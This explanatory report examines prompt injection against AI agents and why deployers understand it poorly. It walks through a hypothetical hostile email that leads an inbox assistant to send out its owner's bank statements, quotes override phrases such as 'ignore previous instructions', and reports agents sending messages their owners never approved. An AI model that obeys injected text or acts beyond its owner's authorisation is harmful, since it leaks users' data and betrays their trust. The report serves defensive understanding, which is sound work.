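# Why awareness of prompt injection has stayed limited among people who deploy AI agents

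## What does someone deploying an AI agent need to know?

An AI agent is a language model with tools. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, it can open files, browse the web, send messages or run commands, often for many steps in a row with nobody watching. The deployer is whoever puts the agent to work and decides what it may read and do. That can be a bank with a security department, a developer who builds a customer service bot, or someone who connects an assistant to their personal email.

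Prompt injection is a security weakness in which an AI agent follows instructions in text written by someone with no authority over it. The text might be a stranger's email, a web page or a comment in a shared document. Security researchers have written publicly about the problem since 2022, and nobody has found a way to prevent it completely in an agent that reads anything and acts on its own. Judging how well deployers understand the problem first requires setting out what they need to know, and little of it is technical.

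### One stream of text

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the program around it has to supply everything the model needs on every call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, does this. The program first builds a prompt that begins with the provider's system message, the list of available tools and the standing instructions for the model. It then adds a description of what the agent may touch, the user's own standing instructions, which it gathers from several places, and a note about the current folder. The user's request comes last. The model then produces either an answer or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

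This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one request, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A web page that the agent fetched early on therefore stays in the text through every later step, until the text nears its maximum length and the program replaces the text with a shorter version. This stream of text is usually called the context window.

Personal agents work the same way with more private material. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install and connect to their own accounts. *Context*, a page of its documentation, lists what the model receives: the system prompt, the conversation so far, tool results, and attachments. Memory is stored in files on disk, but according to the *System prompt* page, OpenClaw copies the main memory file into the context window on every turn. Text that gets into that file therefore reaches the model again in later,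 unrelated conversations.

The program labels each piece of text by role (system, user, tool output and so on), and developers train models to give the owner's text more weight than a tool's output. Deployers could easily overestimate the protection these labels give. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that the style of passages in a test conversation affected the role a model assigned to them far more than the labels did. They trained classifiers to estimate, from the model's internal activations, which role it was assigning to each word. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. In a short conversation about gardening, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every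 line was labelled as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the model's confusion about roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command, and programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data through separate channels. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because following natural language is what makes them useful.

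Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and offer a proof. They consider the best possible guesser, who sees only the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and must tell whether the owner or a stranger wrote it. If both are equally likely, the guesser errs with probability ½ × (1 − TV), where TV measures, from 0 to 1, how far the two kinds of text differ in those numbers. The error is zero only when TV = 1, meaning the two kinds do not overlap. For single words the overlap is certain, since "send" turns into the same numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network the numbers also depend on the surrounding text, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it, so the result is weaker than the abstract suggests. Their theorem also leaves out an important case, systems in which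 a separate program outside the model decides which tool calls go through.

### Injections, jailbreaks and plain mistakes

In direct prompt injection, someone types text into the agent's input to override the deployer's instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a sales chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to talk it into a large discount. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in material that the agent reads during its work. The attacker needs no account and never talks to the agent, but only needs a place to leave text where the agent will find it. The agent's owner may be unable to see that text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction in an HTML comment, a part of a web page's source that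 the agent receives but the browser does not display.

Whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user asked for as well as on its wording. Chang and colleagues imagine a document that contains the line "Send the completed report to the address below." The agent should follow that line if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but should treat it only as text to summarise if the user asked for a summary. A filter that looks only at the document cannot distinguish these cases.

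Indirect injection, in which the user is the victim, differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get a model past its safety rules, for instance to obtain a recipe for a drug. The techniques overlap, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as injections because the attacker imitates a more privileged role in both. Still, a model that refuses every dangerous request may forward a contract to a stranger, because forwarding documents is a routine office task and no safety rule forbids it. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), an experiment on data theft, plain attacks succeeded 0% of the time, while attacks that read like part of the task specification succeeded 31.9% of the time. When the model's confidentiality instructions were deleted, plain attacks still never succeeded, and the success rate of the disguised attacks rose only to 38.1%, a difference within the margin of error. The model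 seems to have treated the attacker's text as part of its task.

Agents also do damage with no outside text involved. For example, an owner writes "clear out the old newsletters" and the agent deletes a folder of receipts. The remedy is a clearer instruction or fewer permissions, and there is no hostile sender to look for.

Honest people can ask an agent for too much, which is a grey area between an attack and a mistake. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes 300 scenarios in which a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a certain person, who later asked for something beyond it. When the agent had no earlier requests from that person to go by, three models carried out the excessive request in 30% to 36% of cases. After a series of ordinary requests had shown what was normal, the rate fell to 7% for claude-sonnet-4-6, but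 only to about 24% for gemini-3-pro and gpt-5.4.

### Context mixing

Most of these problems stem from context mixing, where text with different sources, purposes or levels of trust shares one context window and nothing enforces a boundary between the parts. In prompt injection, a hostile author exploits this, but context mixing can also cause harm when nobody is hostile.

The documentation of openskynet, a project that grew out of OpenClaw's code, gives an example in which Alice writes to an agent about a medical appointment. Bob, who uses the same agent, asks it "What were we talking about?", and the model may answer him from Alice's messages. This can happen because, according to OpenClaw's *Session Management*, all direct messages share one session unless the deployer changes a setting. That default is convenient for a single user, but when a family or a small office shares the agent,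 it can leak one person's messages to another without any attacker. OpenClaw's *Security* notes that information can also move between conversations because an agent with the message tool can, by default, send messages across conversations and chat services.

Information can also leak between one person's tasks. For example, someone might have an assistant sort letters from a clinic in the morning, then ask it that afternoon to write to a client to postpone a meeting. The assistant might include the medical reason in its draft.

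Besides leaking information, an agent can act on a request its owner never approved when it arrives alongside one the owner did approve. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague asked the agent both to do an internal chore its owner had authorised, such as opening a ticket, and to message an outside contact, which the owner had not approved. gpt-5.2 messaged the outsider in 65% of the threads, gpt-5.4 in 34% and claude-sonnet-4-6 in 6%. When the owner added a sentence requiring sign-off for external messages, gpt-5.4 and claude-sonnet-4-6 stopped sending them entirely, but gpt-5.2 still did so in 12% of the threads.

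### An inbox assistant and one hostile email

A hypothetical user, Marta, has an assistant that can read her inbox, open the files on her computer and send mail from her account. Every morning she asks it to summarise the new messages and tell her which need an answer.

One morning Marta has twenty messages. Nineteen are ordinary, and one, from a stranger, reads like a routine note from an accountant's office. It says the assistant should send this year's bank statements to a certain address for the annual reconciliation. The program puts all twenty messages into the model's context window. If the model treats that line as part of its task, it calls the file tool to read the statements into the context window, then the mail tool to send them to that address. It then writes the summary Marta asked for. She reads a tidy list and has no reason to look in her sent folder. The assistant used only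 permissions she had given it, and nobody stole a password or installed malware.

An agent is vulnerable to this kind of theft only when it has private data, reads untrusted content (anything an outsider could have written or altered) and can send information out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but removing one completely is harder in practice than it sounds.

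Suppose Marta blocks the assistant's access to her files. Her bank statements are now safe from this email, but her inbox also contains private material, including contracts, password-reset messages and the letters from the clinic. To keep all her private data out of reach, she would have to give the assistant a separate mailbox with nothing confidential in it. Even then, a hostile email could make the assistant send fraudulent messages in her name, which could harm her contacts even though nothing of hers would be stolen.

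If the assistant never saw text from outsiders, the hostile email could not reach it. This is the most direct defence but the least practical one here, because the assistant's whole job is to read outsiders' mail. Marta could restrict the assistant to senders she knows. But a colleague may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account, and Chang and colleagues list insiders and mislabelled sources among the cases that checking the source alone does not settle.

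The last option is to remove the assistant's ability to send email. It can still read everything and write drafts, but Marta sends them herself. The statements then can't leave by email, though they could leave through a browser if the assistant has one, because a web address can carry data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) opens with an example of this, in which an agent summarising an email fetches an attacker's page with the user's account number in the link. Blocking the browser route as well stops this kind of theft. A hostile email could still distort the summary, or plant a false rule in the assistant's memory that affects its behaviour weeks later. Removing the ability to send is still the right restriction for most people in Marta's position. It adds only a few seconds per message, but she does have to read the drafts before she sends them.

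### Can anyone prevent it completely?

Crude attacks work less often than they used to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,054 cases in which roughly one attack in four succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, a standard injection on a web page succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model but one. When they added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the success rate on all of them rose to between 56% and 70%. It is still unclear whether better training will ever bring such rates down to zero and keep them there.

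Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that training may not solve the problem. In their example, someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains nothing hidden, so whether it is an attack depends only on whether the approval is real. If the agent cannot check, it must pay with the same probability p whether the approval is real or an attacker made it up, because the text is identical. It therefore falls for the attack with probability p and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These error rates always add up to one, so training can lower one only by raising the other by the same amount.

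The proof holds only for claims that the agent cannot verify, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out. An agent can tell the two situations apart by checking a cryptographic signature, looking in the company's records or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also claim that attackers can always invent another context that the available checks do not cover. They support this claim with an argument and an experiment but have not proved it.

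In an experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, an email assistant had permission to read and summarise emails but not to send them. Ordinary emails with a false claim of authority got it to send in 0.67% of cases. When another model wrote the emails and revised them after each failure, with up to 15 rounds in each of three runs, success rose to 96.7%. The most common tactic was to quote an earlier message, supposedly from the user, that gave permission. The attacking model had the assistant's system prompt, which a real attacker often would not. But the best of these emails also worked unchanged on assistants the attacking model had never targeted, in 63.3% of cases for gpt-5.4 and 92.6% for gemini-3-pro.

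The best defense accepts that the model can be fooled and changes the system around it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. Dongol has a machine-checked proof of a version of this principle. In his design, a trusted component fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, and a separate monitor allows or refuses each tool call. At the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. The attacker can then learn only what the same plan would have disclosed with a model that ignores injected instructions, no matter what the attacker writes or how easily the model is fooled. If the monitor instead waits until after the agent has read an untrusted email, and withdraws the tools just before the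 agent opens a secret file, the agent can still leak whatever it already held in memory.

The guarantee assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys. It covers leaks but not attacks that make an agent do something harmful without revealing anything. It also excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, which is how Codex and Marta's assistant work. The protection can also make an agent less useful, because an assistant that loses its mail tool on reading a message can no longer answer that message. Dongol acknowledges that a monitor that refused every call would pass his test.

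The two positions conflict less than they first appear to, because whether a guarantee against leaks is possible depends on how much autonomy the deployer insists on. Deployers can have one, within Dongol's conditions, if they accept an agent that loses powers after reading a stranger's text. No such guarantee exists today for an assistant that reads anything, decides for itself and acts at once, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought one unlikely for as long as general-purpose agents rely on the current class of language models.

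### Why a low failure rate is not safety

Most deployers therefore have only a failure rate to go on, often one published by a vendor, and small rates are easy to misread. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the probability that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. If a better model cuts the rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs a thousand emails to reach the same 63%, and a thousand emails cost next to nothing.

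The formula treats attempts as independent, so it can overstate or understate the risk. A hundred copies of one email may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do much better than the formula predicts, as the climb from 0.67% to 96.7% shows. The rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried. Chang and colleagues sorted attacks by nine properties and found that most of the nine benchmarks they examined cover only a small part of the range. A deployer does better to ask how many hostile texts the agent is likely to process, since anyone who has Marta's address can send one for free, and how much harm a single success would do.

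### Four levels of awareness

It helps to distinguish four levels of knowledge about prompt injection. The lowest is knowing only the name. At this level, Marta has seen "prompt injection" in a headline and would say that it is something hackers do to chatbots. She may well be thinking of jailbreaks, and she changes nothing about her assistant.

The next level is understanding the mechanism. Marta can now explain that her instructions and a stranger's email reach the model as one text, and that the model may follow instructions in either. She could still think of prompt injection as a problem for banks and software companies.

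To recognise her own exposure, she also has to apply the mechanism to her own set-up. She might then say, "Anyone who can email me can write text that my assistant will read, and my assistant can open my bank statements and send mail."

At the last level, she acts on what she knows. She turns off the agent's ability to send messages and reads its drafts, and she asks the same questions again before connecting her calendar or cloud storage.

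People do not always reach these levels in order. A cautious person who has never heard the term "prompt injection" may refuse to let any program send mail in her name, while an engineer who can explain the mechanism in detail may use an assistant at home with all three capabilities switched on.

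## How did the knowledge arise, and how did it travel?

Knowledge of prompt injection has spread from a few specialists through blogs, research papers, an industry list of risks, public hacking games, government advice and eventually the news. Most of the people who passed it on were writing for others who build or protect software. Private users like Marta heard of it late, and by then writers were explaining it with comparisons that suggest the wrong defences.

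### Before the problem had a name

The earliest documented report of prompt injection was a private email. The security company Preamble sent it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and warned that text from a user could override the instructions a developer had given GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes. Preamble then kept the method secret for more than four months because, as its *5 Years of Defending AI* explains, it thought the attack too simple and effective to describe in public. The dates rest on Preamble's own account and the emails it has reproduced, and the company has a commercial interest in having been first because it filed for patents on defences.

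Ten days after that first email, Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to "the equivalent of sql injection", and called this a prompt-injection attack. Preamble and many others credit Willison with the name, but he says @himbodhisattva coined it in this tweet, four months before he did.

In early September, Preamble staff and a researcher at Tufts University posted *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). They gave GPT-3 classification tasks and added a sentence telling it to ignore its previous instructions and choose a particular wrong answer. In the example they show, GPT-3 favored the wrong answer over the right one by nearly 14%. They call this a major security vulnerability. But developers building products had little reason to read the paper,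 because it presents the problem as a case of "adversarial examples", a research term for inputs altered to fool a model, and spends much of its length on ways to measure how similar two sentences are.

At least two parties had noticed prompt injection by mid-May 2022, when companies were already building products on GPT-3. For the rest of that summer, the developers of those products could have learned of it from one tweet.

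### The naming post

Around 12 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a series of GPT-3 experiments on Twitter. He asked the model to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore the directions and reply "Haha pwned!!" The model did so. He then added a warning that the passage might contain tricks that the model must not follow, but it gave the same reply.

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) explained why this mattered outside Twitter. Developers were building products by adding the user's input to the end of their own instructions and sending both to GPT-3 as one piece of text. Anyone who could type into such a product could therefore rewrite its instructions or make it reveal them. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" and hoped for a version of GPT-3 that would accept instructions and data separately. A reader pointed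 out that OpenAI already had a model that did this, and that it was vulnerable too.

Willison soon lost confidence in a fix. Four days after his original post, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but had no reliable answer to this one. In April 2023 he added a note to the original post, saying that separate fields looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. Anyone who had read the post before then would have had to return to it to see the note.

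The first attacks outside a test were pranks. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work, and users quickly got it to threaten the president. Willison noted the next day that Ars Technica had covered the story, and Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained the attack to hobbyist programmers. The security writer Bruce Schneier covered the attack on his blog in *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022), where Preamble's Jon Cefalu commented that he had found it in May. The AI Incident Database (2022), a public catalogue of AI failures, filed a copy of Willison's post as a report on the hijacked bot.

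Readers of these sites were mostly the right people to tell in 2022, because using GPT-3 in a product usually meant writing code. But in every example they saw, a stranger typed a message to a public bot and embarrassed its owner. Someone who learned about prompt injection that month could reasonably think that a private assistant, which only its owner can talk to, was safe.

### From the hostile user to the hostile document

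Academic work also began by treating the user as the attacker. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied two attacks by a malicious user: diverting the model from its task ("goal hijacking") and getting it to reveal its instructions ("prompt leaking"). They stressed that the attacks took little skill. The paper won an award at a workshop on machine learning safety, so researchers in that field noticed it.

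Three months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) observed in *Not what you've signed up for* that everyone had so far assumed the attacker was the person typing. They asked what would happen if the attacker instead left text where the model would retrieve it. They named this attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Text on the page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see it.

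Greshake and colleagues also identified most of the ways such text could reach a model. An attacker could publish it on a website and use search engine tricks to raise the site's ranking, put it in a shared code library, send it by email, or get users to copy and paste it. A short instruction could direct the model to fetch a longer one. They described personal assistants that read an email containing instructions, open private data and send it out, as in Marta's case. They also pointed out that an assistant that could read and send email could spread an injection to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

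All this was public in February 2023, three years before OpenClaw came into wide use. Greshake and colleagues wrote that they hoped to raise awareness, and they seem to have succeeded among specialists. By that August, the industry's main list of risks included the distinction between direct and indirect injection. But their paper is long and technical, and it had no obvious way of reaching people who would later connect an assistant to their email.

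### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software weaknesses to help developers and security teams decide what to fix first. It published its first list for applications built on language models on 1 August 2023, with prompt injection at number one (OWASP, 2023). Prompt injection stayed at number one in the next full edition, released in November 2024 as the 2025 list (OWASP, 2024), and in the 2026 edition, released this August.

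Teachers and journalists spread the list beyond its own readers. Course notes at LMU, a university in Los Angeles, describe prompt injection as the most critical weakness of language models and include an exercise in which students read through OWASP's entries and think of a real situation for each. SC Media, a trade publication, passes OWASP's definitions on to security staff.

OWASP (2026) names developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers as the audience for the new edition. The edition had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, and OWASP's LinkedIn group for the project has over 30,000 members. Many professionals clearly want this material, but these figures don't measure how many of them run an agent, read past the first page, or restricted an agent's access as a result. The list also doesn't help people who don't know they need a security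 document, who probably include most people who install an assistant at home.

For the 2026 edition of its top ten, OWASP asked practitioners to rank the risks and, for the first time, compared their votes with a large set of recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few clean cases reach a public database.

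That may be right for large companies with security teams. It fits small deployers less well, since most of them have no team to fight off attacks. For them, it seems at least as likely that successful attacks go unnoticed. Marta, for example, would see a tidy summary and report nothing. Practitioners may also overrate the danger, and a count of public incidents cannot rule that out. Whatever the reason, people who judge the risk by what has happened to others find it harder to believe in when few cases are recorded.

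### Hacking games

Other people learned about the problem by carrying out attacks themselves. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition with $37,500 in prizes, in which more than 2,800 players from over 50 countries wrote some 600,000 attacks. In each of the ten challenges, a model had instructions to do an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence, and the player had to get it to print "I have been PWNED" or a hidden key instead.

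The organisers had written the instructions according to the best practice of the time and thought them robust. Players beat nine of the ten within a few days, and nobody ever solved the last, which accepted only emojis. On the practice site just 7.7% of about 560,000 attempts worked, but players could try as often as they liked. People probably learn more from that experience than from any definition. Someone who has beaten a carefully worded rule on their fortieth attempt will not put much trust in an instruction telling an agent to ignore suspicious emails.

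*Tensor Trust* (2023) describes a web game that also gave players something to protect. Each player wrote a prompt telling the model to grant access only to someone with the right code, and other players tried to get in without the code. Defenders could therefore see injections succeed against their own prompts, but their only defence was better wording. A player whose prompt held out for a week might well conclude that better wording is enough to prevent injection.

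In both games the attacker typed directly into the model's input. No one played the role of a person whose agent reads their inbox, which is the position of most private deployers. HackAPrompt's organisers also treated injection and jailbreaking together as "prompt hacking". The players had chosen to attack language models, so many of them presumably already knew more than the average deployer. Both teams built their games to collect attacks for research, not to find out how players later set up their own agents.

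### Government advice and the news

On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for cyber security professionals by one of its technical directors, identified only as David C. He argued that even experienced web developers do not understand prompt injection well. He asked organisations to make sure that developers know about it, and noted that many courses on building AI systems cover it but some do not.

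The post spread quickly but lost detail. David C had written that many of the security professionals he talks to, people with a background in web applications, misunderstand prompt injection. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* warned instead that "many users" were making the mistake and putting their systems at risk, a claim about a much larger group that he had not mentioned.

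By the end of that month the Centre's warning had reached a general audience. AI browsers, which can read pages and act on them for the user, had brought the subject into the news that autumn. OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. The next day, Willison (2025) complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI had said very little about injection in the launch announcement. Brave, which makes a competing browser, published its own findings on launch day. Willison (2025) quotes from a demonstration in which a browser agent sets out to open Gmail and put the title of the latest email into a web address.

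A Fox News column on consumer technology then told ordinary readers that attackers can hide instructions in pages, documents and emails, that the agent may follow them, and that OpenAI and the Centre both doubted the problem would ever go away completely. This fair account of the mechanism reached people who might have just installed such a browser, but it appeared more than three years after Willison's post.

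*Beware the poisoned prompt*, an article in the South African technology magazine Gadget, presented prompt injection to a business audience in 2026, the year OpenClaw became popular. Collard (2026), an executive at the security training company KnowBe4 Africa, wrote about agents in human resources, finance and supply chains, and about what employers should teach their staff. Someone running an agent at home, with no employer to train them, would have to work out that any of this applied to them.

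### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection is an old weakness that let an attacker delete a whole database table by typing a command where a username should go. It is named after SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. The standard remedy, a parameterised query, sends the command and the username separately.

Programmers who know this history quickly understand prompt injection, because it also comes from carelessly pasting a stranger's text into the owner's instructions. That is probably why @himbodhisattva, Willison and Hackaday all made the comparison, and why the notes at LMU still use it.

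The analogy with SQL injection fails when people look for an equivalent remedy. People began looking for one within days of Goodside's first tweets. Goodside himself suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks in a strict format, but Brian Mastenbrook soon found a passage that got through. Others proposed using a second model to check for attacks, but Marco Buono wrote an injection that also got the second model to report that all was well.

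David C explains why these attempts keep failing. A database processes commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can enforce the distinction. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score applicants' CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The model processes both the recruiter's request and the hidden text in the same way, as text from which to predict the next token.

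He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into using its own. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Deployers should therefore work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, rather than look for a way to keep hostile text out. If that would be unacceptable, the job may be a bad one for a language model. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more power than that person. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what Marta would let the stranger do.

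The SQL comparison can lead a company to buy a product marketed as stopping injection and consider the matter closed. David C tells readers to be wary of such products. It is unclear how often the comparison has this effect, because his evidence is what colleagues have told him. The comparison is common in print, and journalists have attributed it to the Centre itself. ThreatDown, for example, titled its report on an earlier warning *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*.

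There is still a decent case for comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, and much of it comes from David C's own post. He accepts that SQL injection illustrates a recurring problem in computer security, in which a system handles data as if it were instructions. He also relies on its history. Specialists first described SQL injection in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults, and he fears the same pattern with language models. If he is right about that history, publishing the knowledge did little for many years, and websites became safer largely because programmers' tools became safer.

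The comparison also extends to defences, though the post does not develop this. Parameterised queries work without anyone recognising a malicious username, because the programmer has changed the system so that no username can run as a command. The designs of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues and of Dongol apply the same idea to agents, but they make the agents less useful, whereas a database loses nothing useful when it stops running usernames as commands.

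The comparison with SQL injection explains nothing to people who have never written a database query. For programmers, it seems worth keeping as an explanation of the cause, as long as whoever makes it immediately adds that the fix does not carry over. Willison made both points in his early posts, within four days.

### The confusion with jailbreaking

Collard writes that direct prompt injection is "often referred to as 'jailbreaking'" and gives the example of a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell an expensive vehicle for $1. The customer overrode the dealer's instructions, so this was a direct injection with the dealer as victim. It was not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids selling a car cheaply. Her other example, in which users pretend to be debugging a system, does include both, because some users want to see the hidden instructions and others want the model to drop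 its ethical guidelines.

She was repeating wording that had once been official. OWASP's *LLM01*, the entry on prompt injection in the first edition of the list, said that direct injections were "known as 'jailbreaking'". OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* instead defined jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, in which the model disregards its safety rules entirely, and acknowledged that people often use the terms interchangeably. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as separate but notes that people use them as synonyms. A deployer who reads all of these will find three different accounts of how the terms relate, and the oldest was still circulating in 2026.

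Some of what people know about jailbreaks carries over to prompt injection. Most have heard of someone getting a chatbot to say something outrageous, so they know that ordinary language can defeat a model's training and that an attacker doesn't need to be a programmer. A company with a public chatbot is also right to worry about its own users.

But the word "jailbreak" implies that the user is the attacker, and Marta is her assistant's only user. If she thinks prompt injection is something people do to their own chatbots, she will conclude that she is safe as long as she doesn't do it. She may also look to the wrong people for protection. According to OWASP's 2025 text, developers can build some safeguards against injection into their own systems, whereas preventing jailbreaks depends on continual updates to the model's training, which is the vendor's work. Anyone who confuses the two problems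 therefore has a reason to wait for a better model, but *The Framing Gap* suggests that a better model might still forward the bank statements.

Collard goes on to describe indirect injection accurately, with the example of an invoice containing white text on a white background, and calls it the more insidious form. A reader who stops after her first example would still get the wrong idea of who the attacker is. This confusion appears in both her article and the old OWASP entry, which were meant to inform people, but it would take a survey to find out how many deployers share it.

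### The comparison with phishing

Collard tells readers to think of prompt injection as phishing aimed at an AI. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords or money. According to Fox News, OpenAI similarly compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which people can reduce but never eliminate.

This comparison is the easiest for a non-specialist to understand, because everyone has received a fraudulent email, and in some ways it is the most accurate. In both cases, the attacker writes something plausible and asks for an action that the reader is able to carry out. The comparison also doesn't imply that a complete fix exists, and it places the attacker outside the household or company, as in Marta's case.

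The remedy that people associate with phishing doesn't work well for agents. Collard says companies have spent decades training staff to pause when a message feels wrong. That advice assumes that a person reads the message before anything happens, but an agent reads it first and may act at once, and the person may never see the text. Even a suspicious employee would not see the white-on-white line in Collard's invoice. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues raised a related worry that people might trust an answer from a search engine's chatbot more than a phishing email, although an attacker could have shaped either.

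Advice to consumers shows the same habit. Of the seven steps in the Fox News column, two are to use a password manager and to run antivirus software, with links to the columnist's recommended products. Both are sensible, and a password manager limits the damage if one password leaks. But neither would have helped Marta, because her assistant was already logged in to her mail and nothing it did involved malware. The column begins with better advice, which is to avoid connecting a main email account or cloud storage without a clear reason, and to make the browser ask before it sends or buys anything. But a reader could follow several of the familiar steps, skip the inconvenient ones, and still have an agent with the whole lethal trifecta.

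Collard considers it a valuable skill for employees to ask whether a document might contain a hidden instruction, but she says this cannot stop a sophisticated attack and recommends hard limits on what the agent can do. The comparison of an agent to a gullible new employee seems better used to support such limits, since few managers would give that employee the company chequebook and rely on a training course to protect it.

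People can still help prevent harm without spotting fakes. If an assistant must ask Marta before it sends anything, she can notice that it is asking to send her bank statements to someone she has never heard of, even if she does not recognise the email that misled it.

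## How much do security staff and agent developers know?

Security staff and agent developers are the people most likely to know about prompt injection, because specialists have mostly written for them. Most of the many percentages cited about these groups come from questions about worry, incidents or purchases rather than knowledge, and the most detailed study of independent agent developers has only 28 participants.

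### What surveys of security staff have measured

In September 2026 O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and courses, surveyed 209 security professionals about AI. Markovic (2026), in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, reports that 11% of them worried about prompt injection, while 49% counted data leaks through commercial AI tools among their main concerns and 49% worried about colleagues trusting unchecked AI output.

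Only 11% of the security professionals surveyed listed prompt injection as a top concern, but the others may still know about it. Respondents had met AI-generated phishing more often than any other threat, and 55% had encountered it in the past year. Only about a quarter listed it as a top concern, so many who knew about it left it out. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly suspects that phishing worries people less because it is familiar, since employees get training and filters catch many of the emails. He does think 11% is low for prompt injection, and points to research in which roughly one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text intended to fool an AI.

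Respondents' top worry about agents was excessive permissions or the lack of an obvious owner. An agent's permissions largely determine how much harm an injection can do, as in Marta's case. A security officer who cuts them to prevent the agent's mistakes also limits what an attacker could do, even if the officer never considers prompt injection. But an officer who thinks only of mistakes may restore the permissions after the agent has behaved well for a few months, and good behaviour on ordinary email is poor evidence of how it will handle hostile email.

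The 11% doesn't necessarily contradict the vote for OWASP's 2026 list, in which practitioners put injection first. The same person could honestly rank it first among the risks of applications built on language models, as OWASP's voters did, and leave it off a list of their main worries at work. O'Reilly's respondents also had their colleagues' habits to worry about, and over half said that co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. OWASP's voters also presumably follow the subject already.

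In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), a much higher share of respondents, 87%, said AI vulnerabilities had increased over the past year. The survey asked whether each of several risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same. The report says that 87% identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, but respondents did not compare rates of growth. A risk that nearly everyone thought had grown a little would score just as high as one they thought had grown a lot. The World Economic Forum's press release, *New Report* (2026), says the same 87% "experienced" rising AI-related vulnerabilities, which the question did not ask about either.

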